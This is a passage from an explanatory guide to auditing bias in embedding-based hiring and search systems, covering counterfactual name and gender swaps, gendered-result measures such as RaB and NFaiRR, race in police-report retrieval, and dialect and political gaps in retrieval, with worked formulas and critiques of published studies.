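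But the résumés were about as likely to drop out when Seshadri and colleagues replaced a name with another from the same group, matched for frequency. Changes unrelated to names also had large effects. With Mistral's model, replacing the line breaks in a résumé with spaces removed 73% of the résumés in the top five. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from the models' general sensitivity to small edits. That is still a problem for the candidates who drop out, but it isn't evidence that the models treat one group worse.

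Exclusion also exaggerates the harm from random movement, because it counts only résumés that start at the top. Some of them are there partly by luck, so almost any edit will move some down. An auditor should also count the résumés that move up to replace them.

A difference between the effects of changing a man's name to a woman's and the reverse is better evidence of bias. With Mistral's model, 63% of the top five dropped out when a man's name became a woman's, compared with 28% for the opposite change. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from women's names to men's. The group that most often had the largest share of the top 10% also varied by model. It was white women with Cohere's model (48% of cases) and white men with Mistral's (73%). An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one embedding model applies to another.

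Seshadri and colleagues then added clubs, awards and volunteer work that suggested the same identity as the name. This raised exclusion by 16 percentage points when they changed a candidate from white to Black, but by only 3 points for the opposite change. An audit that changes only names may therefore underestimate how differently a system treats real résumés, which often contain several signals of identity.

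### Grammatical gender in the Malt benchmark

Jouanneau and colleagues at the French freelance marketplace Malt built their benchmark to test how rankings respond to grammatical gender. It has 4,019 invented profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, along with 200 short search queries and 200 longer project briefs. A further 669 profiles are "twins" that repeat existing ones in the other grammatical gender. In French, for instance, "un consultant expérimenté" becomes "une consultante expérimentée". A language model wrote the twins and a person checked them.

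Jouanneau and colleagues keep the competitors fixed, as in step 4 above, and calculate three measures. The first, IoU@10, describes how stable the top ten is:

$$\text{IoU@10}=\frac{\text{cases with both versions in the top ten}}{\text{cases with at least one version in the top ten}}$$

It is 1 if changing the gender never moves a profile into or out of the top ten, and 0 if the two versions are never both there. Mean rank shift is the average number of places between the two versions, regardless of direction. The rank-biserial correlation (RBC) shows which gender the shifts favour:

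$$\text{RBC}=\frac{W^{+}-W^{-}}{W^{+}+W^{-}}$$

To calculate the RBC, the auditor leaves out cases without a shift and ranks the rest by the size of the shift, with the smallest counting as 1. *W*⁺ is the sum of these ranks where the feminine version did better, and *W*⁻ is the sum where the masculine version did. Suppose the feminine version gains one place in one case and loses 2, 5 and 10 places in three others. *W*⁺ is then 1, *W*⁻ is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and the RBC is (1 − 9) / (1 + 9) = −0.8. The RBC would be the same if every shift were 100 times as large, so the auditor also needs to report the mean rank shift.

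Jouanneau and colleagues tested 11 open models. The results for two of them on the project briefs show how much models can differ:

| Model and language | IoU@10 | RBC | Mean rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base, English | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.41 |
| E5 base, French | 0.20 | −0.99 | 525 |
| E5 base, Spanish | 0.41 | −0.98 | 471 |
| E5 base, German | 0.25 | −0.97 | 442 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large, English | 1.00 | −0.27 | 0.04 |
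| Arctic Embed v2 large, French | 0.74 | −0.04 | 114 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large, Spanish | 0.53 | 0.12 | 121 |
| Arctic Embed v2 large, German | 0.73 | −0.10 | 113 |

In English, every model moved profiles by less than half a place on average, and the top ten never changed. In Dutch, the shifts were practically zero. In French, Spanish and German, E5 base almost always ranked the masculine version higher, often by hundreds of places. Most of these shifts were far below the profiles a recruiter would read, but the low IoU@10 values show that the top ten also changed.

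Arctic Embed v2 large did not favour either gender much. It was also the best of the 11 models at finding suitable freelancers for the briefs, with an NDCG of 0.72 for the top ten, against 0.47 for E5 base. A company choosing between these two would not have to give up search quality for fairness. But Arctic's Spanish top ten kept both versions of a profile in only about half of the cases. A freelancer could therefore lose a place because of a word ending, even if women and men were about equally likely to lose one.

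Larger models were not consistently fairer, and the kind of query could change which gender a model favoured. In French and Spanish, Qwen3 slightly favoured feminine versions on short queries and masculine versions on briefs. Auditors should therefore test with the kind of query that recruiters type.

A French twin differs from the original in many words, and the benchmark has no gender-neutral rewrite of similar extent for comparison. Part of each shift, including E5's 525 places, may therefore come from rewriting in general, as with the line breaks in Seshadri and colleagues' test. That wouldn't explain why the masculine version nearly always ranked higher. One possible reason is that a brief asking for a "développeur" shares that exact word with the masculine profile but not with one that says "développeuse". An auditor can test this by writing the briefs in both forms.

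Jouanneau and colleagues resampled the queries but not the twins, so the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of queries. IoU@10 can also depend on few cases, because it excludes every profile whose two versions both rank below tenth place.

### Why pronoun swaps and name swaps can disagree

Gender made almost no difference in the English part of the Malt benchmark, but Wilson and Caliskan found significant gender differences in 17 of their 27 tests on English résumés. The studies used different models, but their methods can also give different results for the same model.

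Tests that swap gendered words and tests that add a name change different amounts of text. People usually write their own profiles in the first person, so an English profile may contain no gendered words. The swapped copy is then identical to the original and can't change rank. Adding a name always changes the text, at its start.

Two names meant to differ only in gender may also differ in how common they are, how many tokens they are split into, and what age or social class they suggest, whereas replacing "he" with "she" changes little besides gender.

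The two audits also reported different measures. With E5 base, English profiles moved by only 0.41 places on average, but almost always in the same direction. A significance test with enough data could count this as a clear preference for men, even though a shift this small would hardly ever affect a recruiter's list.

Which detail an audit should swap depends on what text reaches the embedding model. Jouanneau and colleagues note that many systems deliberately leave names out of the retrieved text. For such a system in France, swapping grammatical gender is a more relevant test than swapping names. For an English-language system that encodes names, the reassuring English results from the Malt benchmark are weak evidence of how it would treat candidates named Fatima and John.

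### Age, disability and place of residence

Few audits of embedding-based rankings go beyond race and gender, but the one by Yashwant and colleagues covers nine combinations of identity signals. It tests the kind of ranking method used in applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to manage applications. Language models generated the 100 base candidates for five job orders and the altered versions of those candidates. The researchers ranked them with a small embedding model they had fine-tuned on pairs of jobs and résumés.

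They evaluated nine measures for the baseline and each of the nine alterations. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, four were borderline and none failed, so the overall rating was "low risk". Three of the borderline results concerned search quality, including one for the baseline. The fourth was for older women with a disability, who had the largest average rank change, although their scores had risen slightly.

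The overall rating could miss some bias. Each altered candidate competed only with others who had the same alteration, so a uniform penalty for older candidates, for example, would not have affected the rank measures. It would have lowered the average score, but the audit passes any change up to 0.02. In the earlier example with 10,000 normally distributed scores, a drop of 0.02 from 0.70 would move a candidate down about 320 places.

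Because of the same design, the audit's "impact ratio", which is the share of the original top ten who are still there after the alteration, can't show adverse impact in the legal sense. Each version of the ranking selects ten candidates out of 100, so every group has a selection rate of 10% whatever the model does.

As few as 84% of shortlisted candidates kept their place after the alterations. The "flip rate" for the same alterations was only 3.2%, below the 5% limit, because it is the number of candidates who crossed the cut-off divided by all 100 candidates, most of whom were never close to it. Without a control edit, it is also impossible to tell whether candidates dropped out because of the identity signals or because any added text would have moved them.

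The audit also cannot separate the effects of age and disability. The baseline candidate is a young man with a French name who lives nearby, speaks only French and has no disability. Every alteration changes at least two of these characteristics, and the one for older women with a disability changes three. A useful follow-up would change one characteristic at a time and keep the competitors fixed. It would also need relevance ratings from recruiters, because this corpus used a preset alternating pattern to label candidates as suitable or unsuitable.

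### Nationality

In the master's thesis *Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems* at the Politecnico di Torino, Shkajoti (2026) tested the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 with 384 synthetic CVs. The CVs form 48 groups of eight matched CVs, one for each combination of two genders and four nationalities (Albanian, British, Italian and Moroccan).

Men scored higher than matching women in 97% of pairs, but by an average of only 0.005. Italian CVs were the reference group and scored lowest. British CVs scored 0.023 higher, Albanian CVs 0.016 and Moroccan CVs 0.006. The thesis doesn't establish whether the model reacted to nationality itself or to how familiar the names and other substituted words were from English text. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that local candidates have the advantage.

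When Shkajoti ranked the eight CVs within each group, a man came first in all 48 groups and a British candidate in 42. No Italian candidate came first. But when she selected the top 10% of all 384 CVs, they included 20 men and 18 women, and the gender difference was no longer significant. The nationality gap shrank but remained, with 14 British, 12 Albanian, six Italian and six Moroccan candidates.

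Both analyses use the same scores but compare each CV with different competitors. Among eight otherwise identical CVs, a consistent difference of 0.005 is enough to decide first place. Across all 384 CVs, differences between jobs and levels of seniority affect rank far more. A recruiter's real list would probably fall between these two cases, since candidates for one job differ in experience but can have very similar scores near the cut-off. Neither figure can replace a test against a candidate's actual competitors.

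### Audits of products in use

The four models Seshadri and colleagues tested are commercial, but an embedding model is only one part of a hiring product. Wilson and Caliskan wrote in 2024 that there were no external audits for gender or racial bias in AI résumé-screening tools, most of which are closed to outsiders.

Researchers have since used other methods to study some hiring systems in use. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines recommendations by pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through games rather than by comparing résumés with job descriptions. The study calculates impact ratios and counts a position as showing adverse impact only if the gap in selection rates is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. It analyzes each position separately because the product serves many employers, and a good result at one does not help applicants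 rejected by another.

An auditor can't tell from such selection rates whether a name or a word ending caused a gap, and a counterfactual test doesn't show what recruiters do with the ranking. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, likewise distinguishes a hiring tool's behavior from the results of the whole hiring process. An auditor with access to a live system can calculate selection rates from its logs and run counterfactual pairs through the same ranker on the same job orders.

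## Testing what a search returns about people

If someone searches "how important is a governor?" and most of the results call the governor "he", the search may strengthen the idea that governing is a man's job, even though the query didn't mention gender. A test of candidates' ranks would miss this representational harm because nobody in the database is competing for a place. An auditor can measure it by running many queries that name no group and counting which groups the top results mention.

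### Counting gendered words

Rekabsaz and Schedl introduced two measures for this test that later studies have reused. They listed 32 words for each gender, such as "she" and "woman" or "he" and "man". In the simpler version, *m*(*d*) is 1 if passage *d* contains any male word and 0 otherwise, and *f*(*d*) does the same for female words. The rank bias (RaB) of the top *t* results and the average rank bias (ARaB) are

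$$\mathrm{RaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big[m(d_i)-f(d_i)\big],\qquad \mathrm{ARaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\mathrm{RaB}_x(q)$$

A positive value means the results lean towards men. ARaB averages RaB over every list length up to *t*, which gives the top passages more weight.

Suppose a query returns five passages. The first and third contain only male words, the fourth contains only female words, and the other two contain neither. RaB for all five is (2 − 1)/5, or 0.2. For the top one, two, three, four and five passages, RaB is 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.25 and 0.2, and the average of these values, ARaB, is 0.52. Reversing the order leaves RaB for all five at 0.2 but lowers ARaB to −0.06, because the passage with female words now comes before both passages with male words.

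A second version of the measures sums the logarithms of the word counts. As printed, it gives a word that appears once a value of zero, so a passage whose only male word is a single "he" counts as having no male words. Adding one to each count before taking the logarithm would avoid this.

Rekabsaz and Schedl tested BM25 and six neural models on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. For each model, they took the 500 queries whose results leaned most towards men and the 500 whose results leaned most towards women. Crowd workers judged that 1,765 of these queries contained no reference to gender. Because the queries were chosen for their lopsided results, their averages don't describe gender-neutral queries in general.

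On average, all seven models returned more passages with male words than with female words. BM25 had a RaB of 0.039 for the top ten, a difference of about 0.4 passages in an average list. One of the BERT models scored 0.056. The neural models scored higher than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons, but the difference between BM25 and this BERT model is only one extra passage in every six searches.

The finding that neural models increase gender bias is now mainly of historical interest. All six models in the original study re-ranked BM25's results, so the study didn't test dense retrieval. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, using a small language model trained to rank passages. Before any correction for bias, it scored 0.047, compared with 0.048 for BM25 and between 0.051 and 0.064 for the four older neural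 models. BM25 had scored 0.039 in the original study, so the reference value also depends on the set-up.

### Measuring how neutral the results are

Like the measure of balance described earlier, RaB can be zero simply because opposite leanings on different queries cancel out.

Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, therefore score each passage for neutrality. With *f* female and *m* male words, their formula for two genders simplifies to

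$$\omega(d)=1-\frac{|f-m|}{f+m}$$

A passage with six female and four male words scores 0.8, and one that mentions only one gender scores 0. In their experiments, any passage with at most one gendered word counted as fully neutral. The score for a whole list, called NFaiRR, is

$$\mathrm{NFaiRR}(q)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\omega(d_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\text{the highest value of this sum that the candidate passages allow}}$$

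From the 1,765 queries, two researchers picked 215 for which they considered biased results socially harmful, such as "when do babies start eating whole foods". BM25 scored 0.786 on these and two small BERT re-rankers scored about 0.85, where a higher score means less bias. In 2020, BM25 had looked less biased than the neural models.

*Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) found that BM25 also had the lowest NFaiRR on the larger set, so the choice of queries doesn't explain the reversal. A more likely reason is that BM25 returns more passages about particular men and women. These passages' leanings partly cancel out in RaB, but they all lower NFaiRR. Rekabsaz and colleagues attribute this to BM25's less accurate results. For example, a poor match for "how do i figure my normal bmi" might be a story about someone's diet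 rather than a formula.

NFaiRR has the opposite weakness, because it never lets one passage balance another. If five of ten passages are only about men and five only about women, the list scores 0, the same as ten passages about men. Abolghasemi and colleagues propose a measure called TExFAIR, which compares the attention that male and female words receive over the whole list:

$$\mathrm{TExFAIR}=1-|p_f-p_m|\times r$$

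Here *p*_f and *p*_m are the female and male shares of that attention, and *r* is the share of attention that goes to passages with any gendered words. The ten passages about men still score 0. A list that alternates between passages about men and women, with gendered words equally frequent in both, scores about 0.89.

Abolghasemi and colleagues also tested five dense retrievers:

| Queries and measure | BM25 | Five dense retrievers | Three re-rankers |
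|---|---|---|---|
| Larger neutral set, NFaiRR | 0.72 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.77–0.78 |
| Larger neutral set, TExFAIR | 0.75 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.75–0.76 |
| 215 sensitive queries, NFaiRR | 0.81 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.88–0.89 |
| 215 sensitive queries, TExFAIR | 0.85 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.88–0.90 |

The dense retrievers gave more balanced results than BM25 on both measures and found relevant passages far more often. But they are small models from around 2020, so their scores are weak evidence about the much larger embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested on résumés.

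A balanced list doesn't show that the model ignores gender either. In a further test, Abolghasemi and colleagues swapped the gendered words and names throughout the collection, searched again and measured how much the lists changed. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, BM25 scored 0.973 on the sensitive queries and the re-rankers scored 0.951 to 0.960. BM25's lists changed least, although they had been the least balanced. The test did not include the dense retrievers.

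### What word lists miss

*Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage in which a nine-year-old patient visits a clinic with "his mother", who finds it hard to manage her son's hair. A method that counts gendered words from a list rates the passage as neutral because the male and female words balance, even though the patient is a boy.

Crowd workers labelled 893 MS MARCO passages as male, female or neutral. The word list used for NFaiRR correctly separated neutral from other passages 78% of the time. That is only seven percentage points better than calling every passage neutral, because the workers had labelled 71% of them neutral.

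Language models can do better than the word list, but the result depends on the prompt. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The word list scored 0.39. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 0.57 with one example in the prompt, but 0.22 with none and 0.28 with three. GPT-4o ranged from 0.23 to 0.46. An auditor labelling with a language model should therefore check the exact prompt against hand-labelled passages from the database under audit.

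### Documents written for the test

Counts of real search results depend on both the model's behavior and the contents of the database. *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by supplying the documents as well as the queries. It has 118 neutral queries on seven topics, including careers, child care and appearance, and 708 documents, which include male, female and neutral versions of each text. Chen and colleagues used this dataset to study gender inside embedding models.

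Two reviewers also labelled each query with the gender stereotypically associated with it, when they agreed on one. For example, they labelled "how to easily clean at home" as female. An auditor can use these labels to check whether a model favours the stereotyped version or favours one gender regardless of the query.

The dataset is small and covers only two genders. One author wrote all the queries, and Krieg and colleagues warn that the stereotypes reflect Western and partly old-fashioned views. Some queries are also less neutral than they look, since someone searching for "hair loss treatment" may need different advice depending on their sex.

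Chen and colleagues compared both male and female wording with a neutral version and found that the two score changes were strongly correlated, at 0.83 to 0.89. A document that scored lower with "women" usually scored lower with "men" too, so an audit that compared only female and neutral wording would have mistaken much of this shared effect for a bias against women.

### An even split, the database or the world

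RaB, NFaiRR and TExFAIR, as used in these studies, all treat an even split between men and women as fair. Using a different baseline can reverse the conclusion. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice of baseline for characters invented by language models. In the US, women make up 33.0% of chief executives and 49.8% of residents. In a hypothetical search about chief executives, women are 40% of the people in the results and 25% of the people in all matching passages in the database. They are underrepresented in the results compared with an even split or US residents, but overrepresented compared with US chief executives or the matching passages.

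| Baseline | Expected share of women | Verdict on a list with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 10 points too low |
| US population | 49.8% | 9.8 points too low |
| People who hold the job | 33% | 7 points too high |
| Matching passages in the database | 25% | 15 points too high |

The database baseline is best for finding out what the ranking adds. Rekabsaz and colleagues calculated that a random order would give an NFaiRR of 0.971 for the whole collection and 0.948 for the 200 passages that BM25 had selected for each query. The better of the two BERT re-rankers scored 0.854, which is 0.146 short of a perfect score. About 0.05 of that shortfall was already present in the 200 passages, and the other 0.09 came from how the model ordered them.

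This doesn't prove that the model is biased toward gendered passages. A random order would put many irrelevant passages at the top, and good answers to questions about people may mention people more often. A fairer comparison would use only relevant passages, but MS MARCO marks only about one per query. The database baseline also can't reveal a problem in the database itself. If every passage about nurses describes a woman, a search that returns only passages about women matches the baseline.

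Zheng and colleagues argue that the gender split among invented characters in a job should not be set to match the real workforce, unless the aim is to reproduce that workforce. The real split partly reflects discrimination and barriers to entry, which invented characters need not copy. This argument is weaker for search, because the results often describe real people. Someone who wants to know who runs the largest companies needs an accurate list. But someone who searches for "how to become ceo" wants advice that applies to anyone, so an even split, or no mention of gender, is a better target.

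Population and even-split baselines are nearly the same for gender but very different for ethnic groups. With four groups, an even split gives each one 25%, however small its share of the population. When Zheng and colleagues compared the same generated texts with even splits instead of population targets for several characteristics, the distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 depending on the model.

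Some evaluations compromise between the make-up of the relevant documents and an outside baseline. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023) describes a shared test for search systems whose geographic target gives equal weight to the make-up of the relevant documents and that of the world population. According to Mousavian and colleagues, the track's gender target similarly averages the make-up of the relevant documents with an even split. If 20% of the relevant articles were about women, the target would be 35%. Such a target requires some correction without requiring people whom the database doesn't contain, but the equal weighting isn't derived from the data. Auditors should report the database's share beside whichever baseline they choose.

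### Race in a search of police reports

Neutral queries can also test how a search treats race. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models* (Dutta, 2026) applies this test to police reports. A language model wrote 50 short incident reports: 20 on violent crime, 20 on property crime and 10 on neutral matters such as witness statements. Each report had five versions, four describing the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic and one not mentioning race. Dutta used six embedding models to compare these versions with 20 queries, such as "Who assaulted someone?"

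"White" barely changed the scores. "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic" lowered them in all three kinds of report, and the drop was statistically significant in every comparison except "Black" in the neutral reports. The effect sizes were all below 0.07, which is tiny by the usual standards.

Dutta also reports two measures for each model. The score gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average similarity among the five versions. Rank displacement is the number of places between a version that mentions race and the one that doesn't, regardless of direction.

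| Model | Average score gap | Average rank displacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM-L6 | 0.0194 | 7.18 |

The model with the smallest score gap had the largest displacement, which can happen when a model's scores lie close together. Dutta advises police forces to switch from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to text-embedding-3-small, claiming this would cut "bias" by 67%. That percentage means little because it compares raw cosines from two different models. The lower displacement is a better argument for the switch, but the audit's design makes it hard to interpret too.

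All five versions of each report are ranked in the same list, which can inflate the measured displacement. Suppose a model reacts so little to race that the versions of each report always stay next to each other. The average displacement would still be 1.5 places if the version without race were always in the middle of its group, and 2.5 if it were always first or last. The best model's 1.82 lies in that range, so its reports may hardly have moved past one another. In the models with larger displacements, reports did move past others, but each report passed can count as five places. In a real archive with one version of each report, 7.44 places might shrink to one or two.

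**Displacement has no direction.** Random movement would therefore raise it too, without disadvantaging any group.

**The audit has no control word.** Any added word might lower the score, as both male and female wording did in Grep-BiasIR. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) also describes a preference for short documents. The result for "White" is evidence against the simplest form of this objection, because "White" is also an added word. But words differ in frequency and in their other meanings, so the audit needs several controls, such as "tall", "young" or "local".

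A grammatical error might also have lowered the scores of the Asian versions. The published examples contain phrases such as "A {RACE} person", and Dutta states that only the descriptor changed. If so, the Asian versions read "A Asian person". "Asian" had the largest effect in both the property and the neutral reports.

The effect of "Hispanic" in violent crime reports seems small but fairly consistent. Dutta gives an effect size of 0.032 and a *t* value of 11.36. With 960 pairs of scores, that *t* value implies an average change of 11.36/√960, or 0.37, standard deviations of the paired differences. The effect size is probably smaller because it compares the change with the spread of all scores, which includes large differences between models and reports. The significance of the change is overstated, however, because the 960 pairs come from only 20 reports, eight queries and six models. The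 published tests also pool the models, so they don't support Dutta's claim that every model is significantly biased.

Even a well-measured drop in rank wouldn't show who is worse off. Dutta warns that investigators may see too many White suspects and miss others, and treats this as a civil rights problem. But a person described as a suspect may be innocent, and may benefit if the police don't find the report. A victim may be harmed if the police never connect two attacks by the same person, and a witness whose statement ranks low may lose the chance to be heard. The reports don't mention the victims' race, so the audit can't show which groups would suffer these harms.

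An auditor could get closer to an answer by measuring how often the search misses a report that investigators needed in solved cases, broken down by the race of the suspect, the victim and the witness. Queries that describe a suspect need a separate test, because race is then part of what the investigator is looking for.

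## Testing whether searchers are served equally

To find out whether a search engine serves some people worse than others, an auditor can reverse the counterfactual test by keeping the documents fixed and changing the identity signal in the query. If the query vector moves from **q** to **q′**, the score of document *i* changes by (**q′** − **q**) · **d**ᵢ. The lead of document *i* over document *j* changes by

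$$(\mathbf{q}'-\mathbf{q})\cdot(\mathbf{d}_i-\mathbf{d}_j)$$

so two documents can swap places only if they differ in the direction in which the query moved. With made-up vectors, a query at (0.6, 0.8) scores the right answer at (0.8, 0.6) about 0.96 and another document at (0.28, 0.96) about 0.94. If a change of dialect moves the query to roughly (0.54, 0.84), the two scores trade places and the wrong document comes first.

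Because the whole list can reorder at once, an auditor learns little from one document's change in rank and instead measures whether the right answer ranks lower or whether the mix of results changes. Tang and colleagues did both, using health questions in two dialects and political questions from the left and the right. They tested BM25 and five dense retrievers: BGE-large, three 8-billion-parameter models (Qwen3, Llama-Nemotron and Octen) and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

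### Health questions in two dialects

The health database contains 112,165 doctors' replies from an online advice service. The reply each patient originally received counts as the right answer to their question. Tang and colleagues took 4,999 questions that a classifier had labelled White Mainstream English and used software to rewrite each one three times with features of African American Language. They also collected 647 questions that patients had written with such features and compared them with 659 mainstream ones.

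Their measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). If *r*_q is the rank of the right answer to question *q*, then

$$\mathrm{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

If the answers to three questions rank 1st, 4th and 20th, MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3, or 0.43. Dropping an answer from first to second lowers that question's score by 0.5, so a gap of 0.05 in MRR between two groups could mean that one answer in ten drops from first to second, or that one in twenty drops from first to far down the list.

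| Retriever | Gap on paired questions | Gap on natural questions | Gain from translating natural questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 (not significant) | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 | 0.023 | 0.077 | −0.005 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.044 |
| Octen | 0.027 | 0.062 | −0.004 |
| OpenAI | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.023 |

In the first two columns, a positive number means mainstream questions got better results. All six retrievers did worse on the dialect versions of the paired questions. BM25 did too, so embeddings can't be the only cause. When a patient writes "docta", BM25 finds no match for "doctor".

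The paired gaps probably overstate the effect of dialect. Tang and colleagues found that the software also garbled some words, such as "mat" for "might", and sometimes changed "I" to "she", which alters who is ill. They did not test a control version with a similar number of random misspellings, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from African American Language and how much from damaged text.

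The gaps on natural questions are larger for every retriever except BGE, and 1.7 times as large on average. But part of this difference may come from what the patients asked about rather than their dialect, because the words most typical of the dialect group included "periods" and "baby".

MRR also treats every other reply as wrong, even one that would have helped just as much. The "right" reply can be doubtful too. In one case, a doctor suggested that a lump below a girl's ribs was a third nipple. These problems matter less in the paired test, where both versions of a question have the same right answer, but even there a lower MRR doesn't prove that the patient got worse advice.

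### Translating the questions

A search engine could try to remove the disadvantage by first translating questions into mainstream English. Tang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, translate the 647 natural dialect questions. Translation helped BGE, Llama-Nemotron and BM25 but made no significant difference to the other three retrievers (last column of the table). Even after translation, no retriever except BGE came close to serving the two groups equally, and BGE's gap was not significant to begin with.

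The experiment also gives a second estimate of dialect's effect on ranking. For Llama-Nemotron and BM25, the gain from translation (0.044 and 0.023) is close to the gap on the paired questions (0.051 and 0.024). Because the two methods are quite different, their agreement is good evidence that dialect itself lowers the answer's rank in these retrievers. BGE's gain of 0.032 and gap of 0.050 are consistent with this.

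For Qwen3, Octen and OpenAI, the methods give different results. The paired questions show a gap of 0.023 to 0.040, but the confidence intervals for translation rule out a gain above 0.014. Perhaps these models handle real dialect well and do worse only because of the software's errors, in which case most of their gap on natural questions comes from what the patients asked. Or the translation may have lost medical details, cancelling out its benefit. Tang and colleagues warn that translations are not guaranteed to be faithful. A doctor could help decide between these explanations by comparing a sample of the translations with the originals.

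### Political news

Political queries often have no single right answer, so Tang and colleagues measured which side the results came from. Their measure, lean, is the earlier balance score applied to a single query. It is the number of right-leaning articles in the top *k* minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by *k*. Five right-leaning articles, four left-leaning ones and one from the centre give a lean of 0.1. The database held about 17,000 articles grouped by news story, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles in each group. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of queries, each with one query from the left and one from the right about the same aspect of the same story.

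In the top ten results, the lean was 0.023 to 0.045 higher for right-wing queries than for the matching left-wing queries, depending on the retriever. All six differences were statistically significant but small. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the gap equals one such swap in every four to nine pairs of searches.

Tang and colleagues also used 2,552 questions from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. Two language models had to agree on each writer's politics after reading the body of the post, while the retrievers received only its title. For these questions, the calculation covers only articles that two other language models judged relevant, and it gives much larger gaps, from 0.069 to 0.195. But a typical list had very few relevant articles, and if a list has only two, exchanging one changes the lean by a full point.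 Over the whole top ten, the gaps were 0.009 to 0.056, about the same size as in the paired test, and BM25's was no longer significant.

The paired queries share a topic but are requests for different information. In the minimum wage pair, one query is about lifting people out of poverty and the other is about job losses. An article on job losses answers the second query better and is also more likely to come from a right-leaning outlet, so a retriever could show a gap even if the searcher's politics had no effect on its results. To isolate the effect of politics, an auditor could put a sentence such as "I usually vote Republican" before a neutral question, and compare the results with those for "I usually vote Democrat" and for an irrelevant sentence such as "I usually walk to work".

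### Is it only the choice of words?

Left-wing and right-wing queries use different words, as do the two dialects, so a retriever could treat them differently just by matching words. Tang and colleagues tried to separate this effect from whatever else the embeddings encode. They gave each word a score for how much more one group used it than the other, and added up the scores in each query. They then fitted a line to the paired queries:

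$$\Delta_q=\alpha+\beta\,(\mathrm{lex}_1-\mathrm{lex}_2)+\varepsilon_q$$

Δ is the difference in reciprocal rank or lean between the two queries in a pair, and lex₁ and lex₂ are their word scores. The intercept α estimates the gap that would remain if the word scores were equal.

| Retriever | Dialect gap | After the control | Political gap | After the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
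| Qwen3 | 0.023 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Llama-Nemotron | 0.051 | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Octen | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| OpenAI | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.045 | 0.029 |
| BM25 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Most gaps hardly changed, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the retrievers respond to more than surface vocabulary. The last row casts doubt on this. BM25 only matches words, so its gaps must come from vocabulary, yet the control leaves them almost unchanged. The control evidently misses much of vocabulary's effect, because one total per query can't capture which of its words appear in which documents. The intercept also describes pairs with no difference in word scores, which are rare in the dialect data, where the average difference was 574 with a standard deviation of 370.

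On the Reddit questions, the same control made the political gaps of BGE and Qwen3 statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the writers' vocabulary and topics may be enough to explain those two models' gaps. The gaps of Llama-Nemotron and OpenAI remained significant whether the analysis covered all the results or only the relevant ones.

The other analysis used linear probes, which here are simple classifiers that predict a query's dialect or political side from a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector. Tang and colleagues trained probes on each layer of the four open models. On F1, a measure of accuracy for which 100% is perfect, the probes reached about 99% for dialect and 85% for politics. At most layers they also did better than probes trained on the input embeddings, before the model had related the words to one another. The models therefore encode something about dialect and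 politics beyond the separate words.

A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the ranking depends on it. Suppose dialect moves every query in the same direction, but all the documents have the same value in that direction. A probe could then detect the dialect perfectly, even though the formula at the start of this section gives a change of zero for every pair of documents. Tang and colleagues therefore call the probes' success a prerequisite for a bias beyond vocabulary, not proof of one. The probes were also applied only to synthetic queries, so the 99% may partly reflect how easy it is to recognize text produced by the rewriting software. Testing whether a retriever uses the dialect signal would require removing it from the query vectors and ranking the documents again.

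### When adapting to the searcher helps

It is sometimes right to give different people different results. *XRAG* (2025), a study of search across languages, gives the example of a tax question from Germany, which needs an answer that refers to German rules. Tang and colleagues mention sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups than in others, so a patient's background can be medically relevant.

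A useful test is whether the same documents would serve both searchers best. Spelling "doctor" as "docta" doesn't change which documents best answer the question about monitoring kidney function during dialysis, so any loss of quality there is a harm. The best documents for the tax question depend on the searcher's country, so a search engine that ignored it would give poor results. Cases are harder when a signal makes a need more likely but doesn't establish it. For example, a question in African American Language doesn't show that the patient has a family history of sickle cell disease, and a retriever that ranked results as if it did could push down the answer to what the patient actually asked.

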